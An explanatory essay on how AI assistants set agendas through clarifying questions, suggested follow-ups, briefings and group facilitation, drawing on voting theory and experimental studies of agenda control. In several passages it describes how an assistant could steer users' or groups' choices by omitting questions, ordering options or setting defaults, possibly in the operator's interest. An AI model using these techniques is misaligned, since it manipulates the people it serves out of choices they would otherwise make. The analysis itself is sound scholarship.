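# AI Assistants as Agenda Setters in Human Deliberation and Decision Making

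## What it means to set an agenda

An agenda setter decides which questions a person or group faces, and in what order. Committee chairs and the officials who draw up the order of business in parliaments have long done this, and AI assistants now do it too, in many small conversations. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024) defines an advanced AI assistant as an artificial agent with a natural-language interface that plans and carries out actions for a user, in line with the user's expectations. The assistant often has to ask the user what those expectations are.

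An assistant asked to suggest a restaurant may first ask whether the user wants meat or fish, whether the place should be elegant or informal, and whether there is a budget. The economist Martino Banchio, who uses this example in an essay for Bocconi University, grants that these questions are reasonable but observes that the user can still feel that the assistant picked the restaurant. The user answered freely, but if the assistant never asked about noise or how far the guests would have to travel, the answers could only sort restaurants by the criteria it did ask about.

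*Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of clarifying questions, has this dependence in its design. Each task contained three smaller decisions, with two acceptable options for each. In one condition, the assistant asked about two of the three and followed the participant's answers, while a random draw decided the third. The researchers did this to compare errors in the parts the assistant had asked about with errors in the part it had not, so the set-up isn't evidence of how commercial assistants behave. But those assistants also have to settle whatever they don't ask about, perhaps by guessing from earlier chats or by choosing what suits the company that runs them.

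Voting theory has precise terms for the parts of this situation. The *agenda* is the set of questions or options that a decision maker faces, and their order. The *agenda setter* is whoever chooses the agenda, whether or not they have a vote. An assistant has no vote on dinner, and Banchio stresses that the final choice stays with the user. The *default* is the option that stands if the current proposal fails. In a legislature this is usually the status quo. Miller (2015) points out in *Complexities of Majority Voting* that doing nothing is almost always a possible outcome, even though nobody proposes it. *Path dependence* means that the outcome changes with the order of the questions, even when the decision makers' views stay the same.

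### Order and content

A person can control the order of an agenda without controlling its content, or the reverse. A clerk who must put every motion to the vote but may choose the sequence controls only the order. Someone who decides which motions reach the floor controls the content, and may have no say in the sequence. An assistant in conversation normally controls both, so the effect of leaving out a question is easily mistaken for an effect of the order in which it asked the others.

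*Two Faces of Power* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1962) makes the classic case for treating omission as power. Political scientists of the time, most prominently Robert Dahl, studied power by looking at decisions: who proposed a policy, who opposed it, and who won. Bachrach and Baratz replied that a person can also hold power by sustaining values and procedural rules that keep certain issues from coming up at all. In their formulation, quoted at length in SLCC's textbook chapter *The Nature of Political Power*, A exercises power over B by limiting public debate to issues "comparatively innocuous to A". Issues on which B might have won a vote then never reach one.

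Bachrach and Baratz's best example is a reading of Dahl's own evidence from New Haven, Connecticut. The Citizens Action Commission neither initiated nor vetoed the mayor's proposals, and Dahl took this to mean it had almost no power. Bachrach and Baratz thought the commission might instead have been so powerful that the mayor proposed nothing it would oppose, which would fit the record just as well. They added that people who dominate in this way may be unaware of it, because nobody has seriously challenged them.

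Dahl's side reasonably asked how anyone could show that this power exists if it leaves no trace in actual decisions. Dahl insisted on testing claims about power against concrete cases in which people made key decisions. It is hard to see what other test would work for a town in the 1950s, because nobody can rerun New Haven's history with the missing issue added. Assistants are easier to test, because a researcher can give the same request to two groups of users, add the missing question for one group, and compare the results. The point about awareness also applies to assistants, since one may fail to raise a question without anyone at the company having decided to leave it out.

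### Arranging a choice without changing minds

So far the people deciding have kept their own views. Persuasion changes those views, and the political scientist William Riker coined the word *heresthetic* to mark the difference. *The Heresthetics of Constitution-Making* (Riker, 1984) defines rhetoric as converting others by argument, and heresthetic as structuring the situation so that others accept it willingly. Riker (1991) went further and said that with heresthetic, conviction is "at best secondary or not involved at all". Drew, Endo and Noguchi, who apply the idea to campaigns for merging local governments, describe the heresthetician as working with tastes that people already have, often by moving the debate to a different aspect of the question.

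Riker's main example is the US Constitutional Convention of 1787. On 17 July, the delegates had just reaffirmed that the national legislature would choose the president. They were due to consider a seven-year term next, and then a ban on serving twice. Houstoun of Georgia, seconded by Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania, moved to postpone the question of term length. The delegates therefore took up the ban first and struck it out by six states to four. When they turned to the length of the term, McClurg of Virginia proposed that the president serve "during good behavior", which meant for life. The motion failed, but it alarmed people, as Riker thinks it was meant to, because it suggested that a president chosen by the legislature would either spend the term intriguing for re-election or have to hold office like a monarch. Riker argues that if the delegates had fixed a long term first, they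 would almost certainly have kept the ban, and McClurg's motion would have made no sense.

The reversal forced a reconsideration two days later, and the delegates switched to electors, but within a week they had switched back. The electoral college came out of a committee at the end of the summer, after much argument and some bargaining with the small states, so the order of the two motions was only part of the reason for it. Riker suspects that Morris planned the whole sequence, but admits that there is no way to verify this.

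Riker's distinction gives a usable test. Take each question by itself and ask the person before and after. If the answers are the same and the outcome still depends on the order, the agenda did the work; if the answers have moved, something persuaded or informed the person along the way. Real conversations mix the two. An assistant that asks "Would you like somewhere your guests will be impressed by?" has put a question on the agenda and has also suggested what a good host cares about. (Media research uses "agenda setting" for something else again, the way news coverage makes some issues seem more important to the public than others.)

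### The majority cycle

It may seem odd that order could change a result while everybody's preferences stay put. The smallest example needs three voters and three options.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | A | B | C |
| Voter 2 | B | C | A |
| Voter 3 | C | A | B |

Among three voters, voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each voter's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a circle, called a *majority cycle*. This is possible because each majority is a different set of people. Larger groups can have cycles too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* presents the same pattern with a third of a group behind each ranking, and traces it to the Marquis de Condorcet, the French Enlightenment philosopher.

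Suppose the group votes on two options and then sets the winner against the third. If the first vote is between A and B, A wins and then loses to C. If it is between B and C, B wins and then loses to A. If it is between C and A, C wins and then loses to B. Whoever chooses the order can therefore determine the outcome without telling anyone anything false.

This assumes that the voters are *myopic*: they answer each question as if no further question would follow. (Voting theorists often say "sincere", which makes the alternative sound like lying.) *Sophisticated* voters answer with an eye to where the remaining questions will lead. Take the first order again, A against B with C waiting. Voter 1 likes A best, but can see that A will lose to C in the second round, and C is Voter 1's worst outcome. B would beat C. So Voter 1 votes for B in the first round, against their own favourite, and B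 goes on to win. Working through the other two orders the same way gives this:

| First vote | Last option to enter | Winner with myopic voters | Winner with sophisticated voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | C | C | B |
| B against C | A | A | C |
| C against A | B | B | A |

When voters look ahead, the winner changes under every order, but each option still wins under one of the three. A setter who wants C can therefore still choose an order that produces it, but needs to know whether the voters look ahead.

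A real case comes from Congress in the 1950s, which Miller simplifies to three blocs. Northern Democrats wanted federal aid for schools, preferably with Representative Powell's amendment denying it to states with segregated schools. Southern Democrats wanted aid without the amendment, and preferred no aid to aid with it. Republicans wanted no aid, but preferred the amended bill to the unamended one. These rankings form a cycle. The amendment came up first and passed, then the amended bill failed, leaving the default of no aid. Northern Democrats could have had their second choice, aid without the amendment, by voting against an amendment they agreed with. Miller adds that this might have badly hurt their standing with liberal and African-American voters, which is a good reason why people who can see ahead sometimes answer myopically. Such votes also make real preferences hard to infer, and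 some suspect that the Republicans backed the amendment only to defeat the bill.

Sophisticated answering requires voters to know which questions remain and how the others will vote on them. Someone chatting with an assistant rarely knows even what the next question will be.

In many groups there is no cycle, because one option, called the *Condorcet winner*, beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote. In our example, B becomes the Condorcet winner if Voter 3 swaps their second and third choices, ranking C first, B second and A third. The order of the pairwise votes then no longer matters, because B wins every vote it is in. Control over content still matters, because if B is left off the list, C beats A by two votes to one, even though a majority prefers B to C.

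Adding an option can be as powerful as removing one. Riker believed this happened by accident in 1787, when the Constitutional Convention was deciding how to elect the president. John Rutledge, who supported election by the legislature and was on the winning side, moved that the two houses vote jointly. This created a third option, and Riker infers a cycle from the votes. Legislative election without a joint ballot had beaten electors, the joint ballot beat legislative election without one, and electors then tied with the joint ballot. After this deadlock, the matter went to the committee that produced the electoral college. The votes are somewhat weak evidence of a cycle, since one of the three links is a tie and the votes were a month apart, with some delegates having gone home in between, but they are better evidence that a new option can upset a settled question.

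A single user with a complete and consistent ranking cannot form a cycle, but order can still affect a user who does not yet know what they want. *Controlling the Conversation* (Banchio, Liu and Perlroth, 2026) models such a user, who learns only the average value of each group of options and myopically picks the group with the higher average.

### Where assistants hold this power

People already consult AI assistants about consequential choices. In a 2026 Opinium survey of 836 UK retail investors, 54% said they had used AI to get investment information, and 43% said they would use it when deciding where to invest. These decisions put their own money at risk, though retail investors don't represent the whole public.

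An assistant sets the agenda most plainly when it chooses which clarifying questions to ask. OpenAI (2026) introduced ChatGPT Work in July, an agent for longer tasks that produces finished documents, spreadsheets and sites. Users can answer questions, change direction and approve important actions while it works. On a long task, the agent may settle on its own any question it does not put to the user.

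Suggested follow-ups appear after the assistant has answered. The AI assistant in Baidu's search engine offers the user three possible next questions at each turn. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Guidance of Multi-Turn Conversation in Industrial Search*, describe how they trained the system on clicks, treating the suggestion a user clicked as better than the ones the user ignored. Users clicked a suggestion in 25.28% of turns, compared with 10.15% with the baseline model. Trained annotators also judged the suggestions more relevant and useful than before, so the gain did not come only from making them more enticing. Still, users click the questions that attract them, and those may not include the one they most need to consider.

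Daily briefings can raise a topic before the user has asked about it that day. OpenAI launched one such feature, ChatGPT Pulse, in September 2025. Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Feature Offers Users a Personalized Daily Briefing* (2025) described five to ten cards a day, based on the user's earlier conversations. OpenAI has since moved to retire Pulse and shift its updates into scheduled tasks. There, users can ask for a daily briefing once, and the assistant still chooses what each one contains.

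With shopping assistants such as Amazon's Rufus, the agenda is largely the order of recommendations. ProMarket notes that AI advice now appears within search and shopping pages and is frequently the first recommendation a shopper sees. Its fluent prose both ranks the products (heresthetic) and argues for them (rhetoric). Only an experiment that varies the order while keeping the wording fixed could separate the two effects.

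An assistant can also act as a *facilitator*, running a group discussion without having a vote in it. Like a committee chair, it decides which topic the group takes up next and when to move on. The participants' preferences can form a majority cycle, which can't happen in a chat with one user.

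## How a fixed order of votes decides the winner

When a facilitator puts more than two options to a vote, the group needs a procedure for choosing a single winner through a series of majority votes. Parliaments commonly use one of two procedures. Both take the options in an order set before the first vote (a *fixed agenda*), and whoever sets that order can sometimes decide which option wins. Whether they can depends largely on which procedure the group uses and whether the voters look ahead to later votes.

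### The amendment and successive procedures

In the *amendment procedure*, the group votes between the first two options, then between the winner and the third option, and so on down the list. The option that wins the last vote is chosen. In the *successive procedure*, the group votes on one option at a time. If a majority accepts an option, it wins and the voting stops. If not, the group discards it and moves on to the next.

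According to *Parliamentary Voting Procedures* (Bredereck, Chen and colleagues, 2015), the US Congress and the parliaments of the United Kingdom, Finland, Sweden and Switzerland use the amendment procedure, while Germany, France, Spain, Norway and many other European countries use the successive procedure. Under the successive procedure, a myopic voter accepts an option only if they prefer it to every option still to be voted on.

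With myopic voters, each option in the three-way majority cycle could win these pairwise votes by entering last. In a longer cycle, the setter also has to order the earlier options. The setter starts with an option that beats the favourite, follows it with one that beats that option, and continues around the cycle until the favourite enters last.

The recipe works only if the favourite belongs to the *top cycle*, the smallest set of options whose members all beat every option outside the set. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only member, so it wins under any order.

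The successive procedure doesn't give a Condorcet winner the same protection. Suppose three voters have these rankings:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | A | B | C |
| Voter 2 | C | B | A |
| Voter 3 | B | A | C |

B is the Condorcet winner, because Voters 2 and 3 prefer it to A, and Voters 1 and 3 prefer it to C. But if B comes up first, only Voter 3 accepts it, because Voter 1 hopes for A and Voter 2 hopes for C. The group then chooses between A and C, and A wins by two votes to one, even though two of the three voters prefer B to A.

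B would beat either A or C one on one, so there is no cycle. It lost because it was voted on first, against A and C together, and the votes against it came from opposite sides. If A or C had come first, that option would have received one vote and dropped out, and B would then have beaten the other. Bredereck and colleagues note that, with myopic voters, a Condorcet winner is sure to win the successive procedure only if it is in one of the last two places on the agenda. They also mention a convention of putting the most extreme option first, which would have let B win because these rankings fit a left-right line with B in the middle.

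The successive procedure is easier to control than the amendment procedure. *On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners* (2025) credits Duncan Black and Nicholas Miller with the general result that if some agenda makes an option win under the amendment procedure, some agenda also makes it win under the successive procedure.

### McKelvey's theorem

Three options in a cycle give the setter three possible results. In 1976, the political scientist Richard McKelvey showed that the setter can have far more choice when the group is deciding among a range of policies. Each policy can be drawn as a point on a graph, for example with the size of a town's budget on one axis and the share that goes to schools on the other. Each voter has a favourite point and prefers policies closer to it. McKelvey proved that unless some point is unbeaten in head-to-head votes,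 a finite sequence of policies leads from any starting policy to any target, with a majority preferring each policy to the one before it. If the setter proposes them in that order and the voters are myopic, every proposal passes.

We can see how this works in three votes on dividing money. Suppose three voters start with 100 units split almost evenly. Each cares only about their own share, and Voter 1 sets the agenda.

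| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Who votes for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 33 | 33 | 34 | |
| First proposal | 50 | 50 | 0 | Voters 1 and 2 |
| Second proposal | 80 | 0 | 20 | Voters 1 and 3 |
| Third proposal | 99 | 1 | 0 | Voters 1 and 2 |

Every proposal passes by two votes to one. By the end, Voters 2 and 3 have one unit between them, and both would prefer the original split. Each voted for some of the proposals that led there, because those proposals gave them more than the splits they replaced. Any split can be defeated this way, since whenever one voter holds something, the other two can vote to take it and share it.

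McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the result well beyond voters who judge options by their distance on a map. It requires only that voters have continuous preferences and that no two voters have exactly the same preferences over even a small region. He added that an agenda can lead to virtually any point, including one that everybody likes less than some alternative.

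The theorem does not apply when the options lie on a single left-right line. Suppose three voters want budgets of 10, 20 and 60 million, and each prefers amounts closer to their own. A budget of 20 million beats anything larger with the votes of the first two, and anything smaller with the votes of the last two. The middle voter's favourite is therefore a Condorcet winner, and once the group has chosen it, no majority will vote to replace it.

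With two dimensions, there is almost never a policy that no other policy can beat. *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) gives the exact condition for an odd number of voters. A *median line* has no more than half of the voters' favourite points on either side of it, and a policy is unbeaten only if every median line passes through it. When three voters' favourite points form a triangle, each side lies on a median line. Those three lines have no point in common, so every policy loses to some other policy.

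Feld and colleagues also show that the setter's strategy depends on demanding conditions. The setter has to know everyone's preferences to plan the chain of votes, which is hard for most committee chairs but easy for a facilitator that has just collected everybody's rankings. Voters also have to act on even tiny differences between options. In the last vote of the money example, Voter 2 accepts 1 unit instead of nothing while Voter 1 gains 19. If Voter 2 finds that insulting and refuses, the group stays at (80, 0, 20).

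The default's place in the order of votes probably matters more. In the money example, the default was an even split, which was eliminated in the first vote. British and American parliamentary procedure normally puts the default in the last vote, so any other proposal has to beat it to win. Voter 1 could then get at most 66 units, by offering 34 to Voter 2, who would otherwise have 33, and nothing to Voter 3. That is twice what Voter 1 started with but far less than 99, and Voter 1 could get it with a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal.

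The chain may also be too long to be practical. Feld and colleagues work out how long it must be using the *yolk*, the smallest circle that touches every median line. Its centre is roughly the middle of the electorate, and its radius measures how far the voters are from having an unbeaten point. Their geometry implies that a winning proposal can lie at most two radii further from the centre than the policy it replaces. If the radius is 1 and the setter's favourite lies 20 further out than the default, the setter needs at least ten votes, and the proposals may have to swing back and forth across the map. Moving a group towards the middle is much easier. Because a larger radius allows bigger steps outward, McKelvey's setter can do the most damage in a group whose members are badly divided on several issues.

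### Voters who look ahead

Sophisticated voters reason backwards from the last vote. They work out which option would win it in each case, treat the vote before it as a choice between those results, and so on back to the first vote. In the successive example where B came up first, Voter 2 sees that rejecting B leads to A, which Voter 2 likes least, so Voter 2 accepts B and B wins.

*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) uses a four-option example to show how much this kind of reasoning can hurt a setter.

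| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Fourth choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Z | W | X | Y |
| Voter 2 | X | Y | Z | W |
| Voter 3 | Y | Z | W | X |

The agenda setter has no vote and likes W best, then X, then Y, then Z. Z is the default. Majorities of the three voters prefer W to X, X to Y and Y to Z, but also Y to W and Z to X. All three prefer Z to W.

If the voters are myopic, the setter uses the amendment procedure and proposes Y, then X, then W. Each proposal beats the one before it. The group ends up with W, which every voter likes less than the default.

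Sophisticated voters facing the same agenda would choose Y. They can see that W would beat X in the last vote, so accepting X would lead to W. Because a majority prefers Y to W, X fails and Y then beats W.

The setter can improve on Y by proposing X first and then Y. If the voters reject X, Y will beat Z in the final vote. A majority prefers X to Y, so X passes and then beats Y. The setter gets their second choice, even though a majority would rather have kept Z.

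If Z enters first, no fixed amendment agenda can lead sophisticated voters to choose W, because Z *covers* W. Option A covers option B if a majority prefers A to B and every option that beats A also beats B. Here Z beats W, and Y, the only option that beats Z, also beats W. The *uncovered set* contains every option that no other option covers, in this case X, Y and Z.

The political scientists Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast proved in 1984 that, under a fixed amendment agenda with sophisticated voters, a setter can obtain only options that the default does not cover. To move voters off the default, the setter needs a threat, meaning a later option on the agenda that would beat the default if they kept it. Y is the threat that lets the setter pass X instead of the default, Z. The setter cannot pass W this way because any option that beats Z also beats W, so the same threat would make voters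 give up W too.

An earlier version, *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions* (1981), makes the broader argument that knowing only which options beat which others tells us little about what a group will choose, because the rules for building the agenda impose their own limits.

Later work suggested that the agenda setter's power is even more limited. Banks (1985), in *Sophisticated voting outcomes and agenda control*, showed that sophisticated voters may rule out even some uncovered options, and identified exactly which options can win under the amendment procedure. McKelvey, in *Covering, Dominance, and Institution-Free Properties of Social Choice* (1986), found that the uncovered set also contains the outcomes of two-candidate elections and of small committees whose members cooperate. He also showed that the size of the yolk limits the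 size of this set, so the setter has little room to steer the outcome when a group is close to having an unbeaten policy.

Peter Ordeshook and Thomas Schwartz objected that this reassuring conclusion depends on the type of agenda. In *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* (1987), they pointed out that earlier researchers had assumed amendment agendas, while Congress and committees often use other types. When they allowed every type that common parliamentary practice permits, the setter's influence grew again, even with strategic voters.

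This can happen under the successive procedure when the same four options are voted on in the order W, X, Y, Z. Sophisticated voters reason backwards from the last vote, in which Y would beat Z. Knowing this, a majority would accept X to avoid Y. Voters 1 and 3 therefore accept W in the first vote, because the alternative is X. The setter gets W even though all the voters prefer the default to it.

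| Procedure and order | Winner with myopic voters | Winner with sophisticated voters |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment: Z against Y, then X, then W | W | Y |
| Amendment: Z against X, then Y | Y | X |
| Successive: W, X, Y, Z | Y | W |

In the last row the voters would have done better, by majority opinion, if they hadn't looked ahead. Foresight protects a group against some agendas and exposes it to others. (A setter who can choose each proposal after seeing the last vote may escape the Shepsle–Weingast limit even under the amendment procedure.)

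### Finding a winning agenda

Bredereck and colleagues proved that a setter who knows the full rankings of myopic voters can find a winning agenda, or establish that there isn't one, in *polynomial time*. This means that the number of computing steps grows only as a fixed power of the number of voters and options, far more slowly than the number of possible orders, which is already 3,628,800 for ten options.

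For the successive procedure, the setter builds the agenda from the back. The setter puts the favourite last, then looks for an option that no majority prefers to everything already placed, and puts it in front, where it will fail when its turn comes. This repeats until every option has a place. If at any point each remaining option would win a majority against all those already placed, no order can make the favourite win. With *n* voters and *m* options, the number of steps grows in proportion to *n* × *m*². For the amendment procedure, the setter checks whether the favourite is in the top cycle and then goes backwards around that cycle to set the order, which takes somewhat more work.

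When the setter knows only part of the voters' rankings, deciding whether an option can possibly win is NP-complete under both procedures, even if the order of votes is already settled. No known method solves every such problem in polynomial time, though the difficulty disappears if the number of options is small and fixed. An AI facilitator that asks each participant for a full ranking would therefore gather exactly the information a setter needs.

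A fast search for a winning agenda is useful only if one exists. Bredereck and colleagues also tested 135 real sets of rankings from PrefLib, a public library of preference data. Each set had between 5 and 14,081 voters. For each one, they counted how many options other than the original winner could win under some agenda.

| | Successive procedure | Amendment procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Three or four options | 15.7% | 0% |
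| Five or more options | 8.1% | 3.5% |

These are averages, and in many elections the share was zero under both procedures. The 0% figure covers 108 elections. No reordering could change the amendment winner in any of them, so all 108 must have had a Condorcet winner. In some of these elections, the setter could still change the winner under the successive procedure, where the order of votes can matter even without a cycle.

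This is good evidence that majority cycles are rare when people rank a short list of options. It is weaker evidence about parliaments, where parties have reasons to create cycles by adding amendments. The calculation assumes a fixed list, so these percentages understate the power of a setter who can also add and remove options.

### Evidence from real committees

Studies of parliaments differ on how often members look ahead. Bredereck and colleagues cite Enelow and Koehler, who concluded that sophisticated voting does occur in Congress, and Rasch, who found that members of the Norwegian parliament very rarely got a better result by voting against their true preferences. Neither finding establishes what members understood, because people may see where a vote will lead and still vote myopically because they have to answer to their supporters, as with the Powell amendment.

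The economist Charles Plott and the legal scholar Michael Levine had a chance to test agenda influence in their large flying club, which was about to decide how many aircraft to have and of which types. As they explain in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), preliminary meetings had cut hundreds of thousands of possible fleets down to a few hundred, but members still held strong and conflicting opinions. The club was to meet once and decide by majority vote. Plott and Levine had their own preferences about the fleet and an opportunity to shape the agenda.

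Members cannot compare a few hundred fleets two at a time in a meeting, so the agenda has to group them, perhaps by putting the number of aircraft to a vote before the types. Each vote then eliminates many fleets at once. Levine and Plott (1975) argued in *On Using the Agenda to Influence Group Decisions* that this grouping strongly influences what a group chooses, and that its influence is systematic enough to model mathematically. They supported this with the club's decision and several series of laboratory experiments.

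They wrote that, within a range of circumstances, it appears possible to control a group's decision through the agenda alone, but they did not yet know where that range ends. The club's case alone can't establish that the agenda controlled the decision, because the club met only once and nobody knows what it would have bought under a different agenda. The laboratory committees therefore matter for the general claim. But even if a setter succeeds every time, that doesn't show the voters were myopic, since a well-chosen agenda can also work on voters who look ahead.

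Fischbacher and Schudy come closer to answering that question in *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions* (2020). They used data from 225 participants at the University of Konstanz, who voted in committees of three. Each committee considered three proposals, one after another, and could pass any number of them. Each proposal gave one member 6 points and took 2 points from each of the other two. Everyone knew these payoffs. Participants played twelve rounds with changing partners and could not talk to each other.

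If members were selfish, the order of votes would make no difference, whether or not they looked ahead. A myopic member would vote against both proposals that reduced their points, so every proposal would fail. A sophisticated member would do the same. By the third proposal, nobody could hope for any more favours, so it would fail. Members could predict this, so they would have no reason to support the second proposal either, or the first.

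The order made a large difference. In some sessions, the computer ordered the proposals randomly, and in others, one member chaired the committee and chose the order. The ballot was either open, so members saw who had voted for what, or secret. The table shows how often members voted for a proposal that lost them points.

| | First proposal | Second proposal | Third proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order, secret ballot | 35% | 22% | 10% |
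| Chair's order, secret ballot | 45% | 32% | 20% |
| Random order, open ballot | 67% | 40% | 15% |
| Chair's order, open ballot | 75% | 51% | 28% |

Members were trading votes without being able to make promises. Those whose own proposals came later supported earlier ones, hoping the beneficiaries would return the favour. The first beneficiary has the most later votes in which to do so, and the third has none. The random orders best measure the advantage of an early place, because nobody chose them, and under an open ballot support fell from 67% for the first proposal to 15% for the third.

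Pure myopia doesn't easily explain this. A member who ignored the later votes would have had no selfish reason to give up 2 points, and members gave them up more readily when doing so was likely to benefit them. With an open ballot and a chair, members whose own proposal came second earned an average of 2.40 points more by supporting the first proposal than by opposing it. With a secret ballot and a chair, they earned 0.05 points less. Some members still voted for the first proposal when doing so didn't benefit them, which Fischbacher and Schudy attribute to generosity or concern for the group's total. Each proposal that passed added 2 points to that total.

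Chairs put their own proposal first in 61% of rounds, second in 31% and last in 8%, and they put it first more often as the experiment went on. The other members noticed, and their reaction depended on where the chair had placed their own proposals. Under the secret ballot, members whose proposal came last supported the first proposal only 19% of the time if it was the chair's, compared with 48% if it was another member's. Under the open ballot, the figures were 60% and 76%. Members whose proposal came second tended to support the chair's proposal more than another member's.

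So the members who lost out punished the chair, but not enough to make going first a bad choice. Under the secret ballot, chairs also returned favours more often than other members did, which may have helped keep the others willing to trade.

The committees knew all three proposals, the order of the votes, and everybody's payoffs before the first vote, which is more than most people who face an agenda know. Fischbacher and Schudy contrast their results with an experiment by Alessandra Casella, in which members kept their preferences private and voted by secret ballot. In her experiment, the chairs used the order to signal which proposals mattered most to them, and had little chance to use it to build coalitions.

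## Setters who choose each proposal after seeing the last vote

With a fixed agenda, the setter chooses every proposal before anyone votes. An assistant usually makes a suggestion, reads the reply, and then decides what to suggest next. Ali and colleagues call this *real-time agenda control*, and it can be far more powerful than a fixed agenda, even over voters who look ahead.

### One offer, take it or leave it

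*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models an official, such as a school superintendent, who asks local voters to approve a budget. The official wants the largest budget possible, knows what the voters want, and makes one proposal. If a majority rejects it, a default budget set by law takes effect. Nobody else can make a proposal, so the voters can't hold out for the budget they like best.

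Suppose the deciding voter wants a budget of 50 and dislikes being over it as much as being under it by the same amount. If the default is 20, which is 30 too low, the voter will accept any budget from 20 to 80.

| Default | Largest budget the voter accepts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 20 | 80 |
| 40 | 60 |
| 50 | 50 |

The official can get more when the default is worse. This led Romer and Rosenthal to the odd conclusion that most voters may be better off if the official can impose some tax without asking them. If schools get nothing when the vote fails, our voter ends up with a budget of 100, which they like no better than having no schools. If the official can levy 40 without a vote, the voter ends up with a budget of 60.

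They suggested Oregon as a place to test the model. A school district there could levy a certain amount without a vote, calculated from a base related to its 1916 spending plus 6% a year. Two districts whose voters wanted the same schools could therefore have very different defaults because of what they had spent six decades earlier. If the model is right, the district with the lower default should approve the larger budget, provided both defaults are below what the middle voter wants.

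The same logic applies to an assistant's suggestions. A traveller stranded at midnight will accept a worse hotel than someone booking a month ahead, because the alternative is a night at the airport. But an assistant may also be able to choose the default, which Romer and Rosenthal's official cannot do. If it says "I'll renew your current plan unless you pick another", it sets both the offer and what happens if the user declines.

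### Three rounds

The four-option example from the last section can show what more rounds can do. The setter has no vote and ranks the options W, X, Y, Z from best to worst. Z is the default.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Fourth choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Z | W | X | Y |
| Voter 2 | X | Y | Z | W |
| Voter 3 | Y | Z | W | X |

With a fixed amendment agenda, the setter could get sophisticated voters to choose X but never W. Now suppose there are three rounds, and the setter chooses each proposal after seeing the previous vote. A proposal that passes becomes the default for the next round, and the default after the third round is final.

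We can work backwards from the last round. Nobody has to think about later votes then, so the setter proposes their favourite among the options that a majority prefers to the default. If the default is still Z, only Y can pass. If it is Y, the setter proposes X, and if it is X, the setter proposes W.

In the second round, the voters know all this. Suppose the default is still Z and the setter proposes Y. If the voters reject Y, the default stays at Z and the group ends up with Y anyway. If they accept it, the setter will propose X in the last round and the group will end up with X. Voters 1 and 2 prefer X to Y, so they vote for Y and it passes.

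In the first round, the setter again proposes Y. If the voters reject it, they face the situation we have just worked out, which ends at X. If they accept it, the setter proposes X and then W, and the group ends at W. Voters 1 and 3 prefer W to X, so they accept. This table gives the final outcome for every default and number of rounds:

| Default | One round left | Two rounds left | Three rounds left |
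|---|---|---|---|
| W | W | W | W |
| X | W | W | W |
| Y | X | W | W |
| Z | Y | X | W |

The setter gets W whatever the default was. Yet all three voters prefer Z, where they started, to W.

Voters 1 and 3 pass every one of these proposals, even when that means voting for their last choice over their first. Voter 1 does this in the first round, voting for Y over Z, and Voter 3 does it in the second, voting for X over Y. Both votes make sense because each voter is choosing whether the final outcome will be W or X.

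The three voters could keep Z if they all agreed to reject every proposal. But in the last round the setter would propose Y, and Voters 2 and 3 would break the agreement by voting for it. Voter 1 expects this, and so votes for W when the setter proposes it earlier.

The setter makes the same proposals in the same order as with myopic voters, and each still passes by two votes to one. An observer could tell whether the group is looking ahead only from the individual votes. Myopic voters would pass Y with the votes of Voters 2 and 3, X with those of Voters 1 and 2, and W with those of Voters 1 and 3. Ali and colleagues also point out that the setter could skip the intermediate steps and propose W in the first round. It would pass because the voters know that rejecting it leads to X. In a single vote, the group would then replace the default with something that every member likes less.

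Flexibility helps because the setter can respond differently to a yes and a no. The setter moves on to X and W after a yes to Y, but proposes Y again after a no. With a fixed agenda, the later proposals would have to be the same either way.

### When the setter always wins

Ali and colleagues call a decision *manipulable* if, for every option except the setter's favourite, there is another option that both the setter and a majority of voters strictly prefer. Our example is manipulable because the setter and a majority prefer Y to Z, X to Y, and W to X. Their main theorem covers a finite list of options with no ties in anybody's preferences. If the number of rounds is at least the number of options minus one, the setter gets their favourite from every possible default if and only if the decision is manipulable.

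To see why the "only then" is needed, suppose we change three of the majorities in the example so that X beats both W and Z, and W beats Y, which makes X a Condorcet winner. If Z is the default, the setter ends up with X however many rounds there are. In the last round, X is the setter's best option among those the voters would accept. The voters know they can get X by waiting, so they reject W.

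This setter would do better with less freedom. If the setter could make a binding promise to propose only W and then Y, the voters would accept W to avoid ending up with Y. Without a binding promise, the voters wouldn't believe that Y was coming, because they would know that the setter would rather propose X. So making a setter publish the agenda in advance and stick to it doesn't always protect the voters.

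Changing the voting procedure doesn't protect them either. The amendment and successive procedures can produce different winners when the agenda is fixed, but Ali and colleagues proved that both lead to the same result when the setter has real-time control.

Decisions over a short list of options are probably not often manipulable. Whenever there is a Condorcet winner that isn't the setter's favourite, no majority will vote to replace it, so the condition fails. Judging by the elections that Bredereck and colleagues examined, short lists usually have a Condorcet winner.

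The answer is very different when a group decides several issues at once and each is a matter of degree. If we represent policies as points in a space with one dimension per issue, as McKelvey did, a setter can almost always manipulate the decision when there are three or more dimensions.

The argument is geometric, with the current policy and the setter's favourite as two points in three-dimensional space. A tiny step at right angles to the direction of the favourite leaves the setter almost no worse off. These steps form a plane, and voters' preferences almost never balance in every direction on a plane, so a majority will favour at least one of them. The setter proposes that step, tilted very slightly towards their own favourite. In two dimensions, the steps at right angles form only a line, and preferences can easily balance on a line, with the middle voter preferring no change.

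In three dimensions, the result holds even if the voters nearly agree and the setter's favourite is far away. A fixed agenda would keep that group close to where it started. But the setter may need a great many rounds, each a small step, to get close to the favourite.

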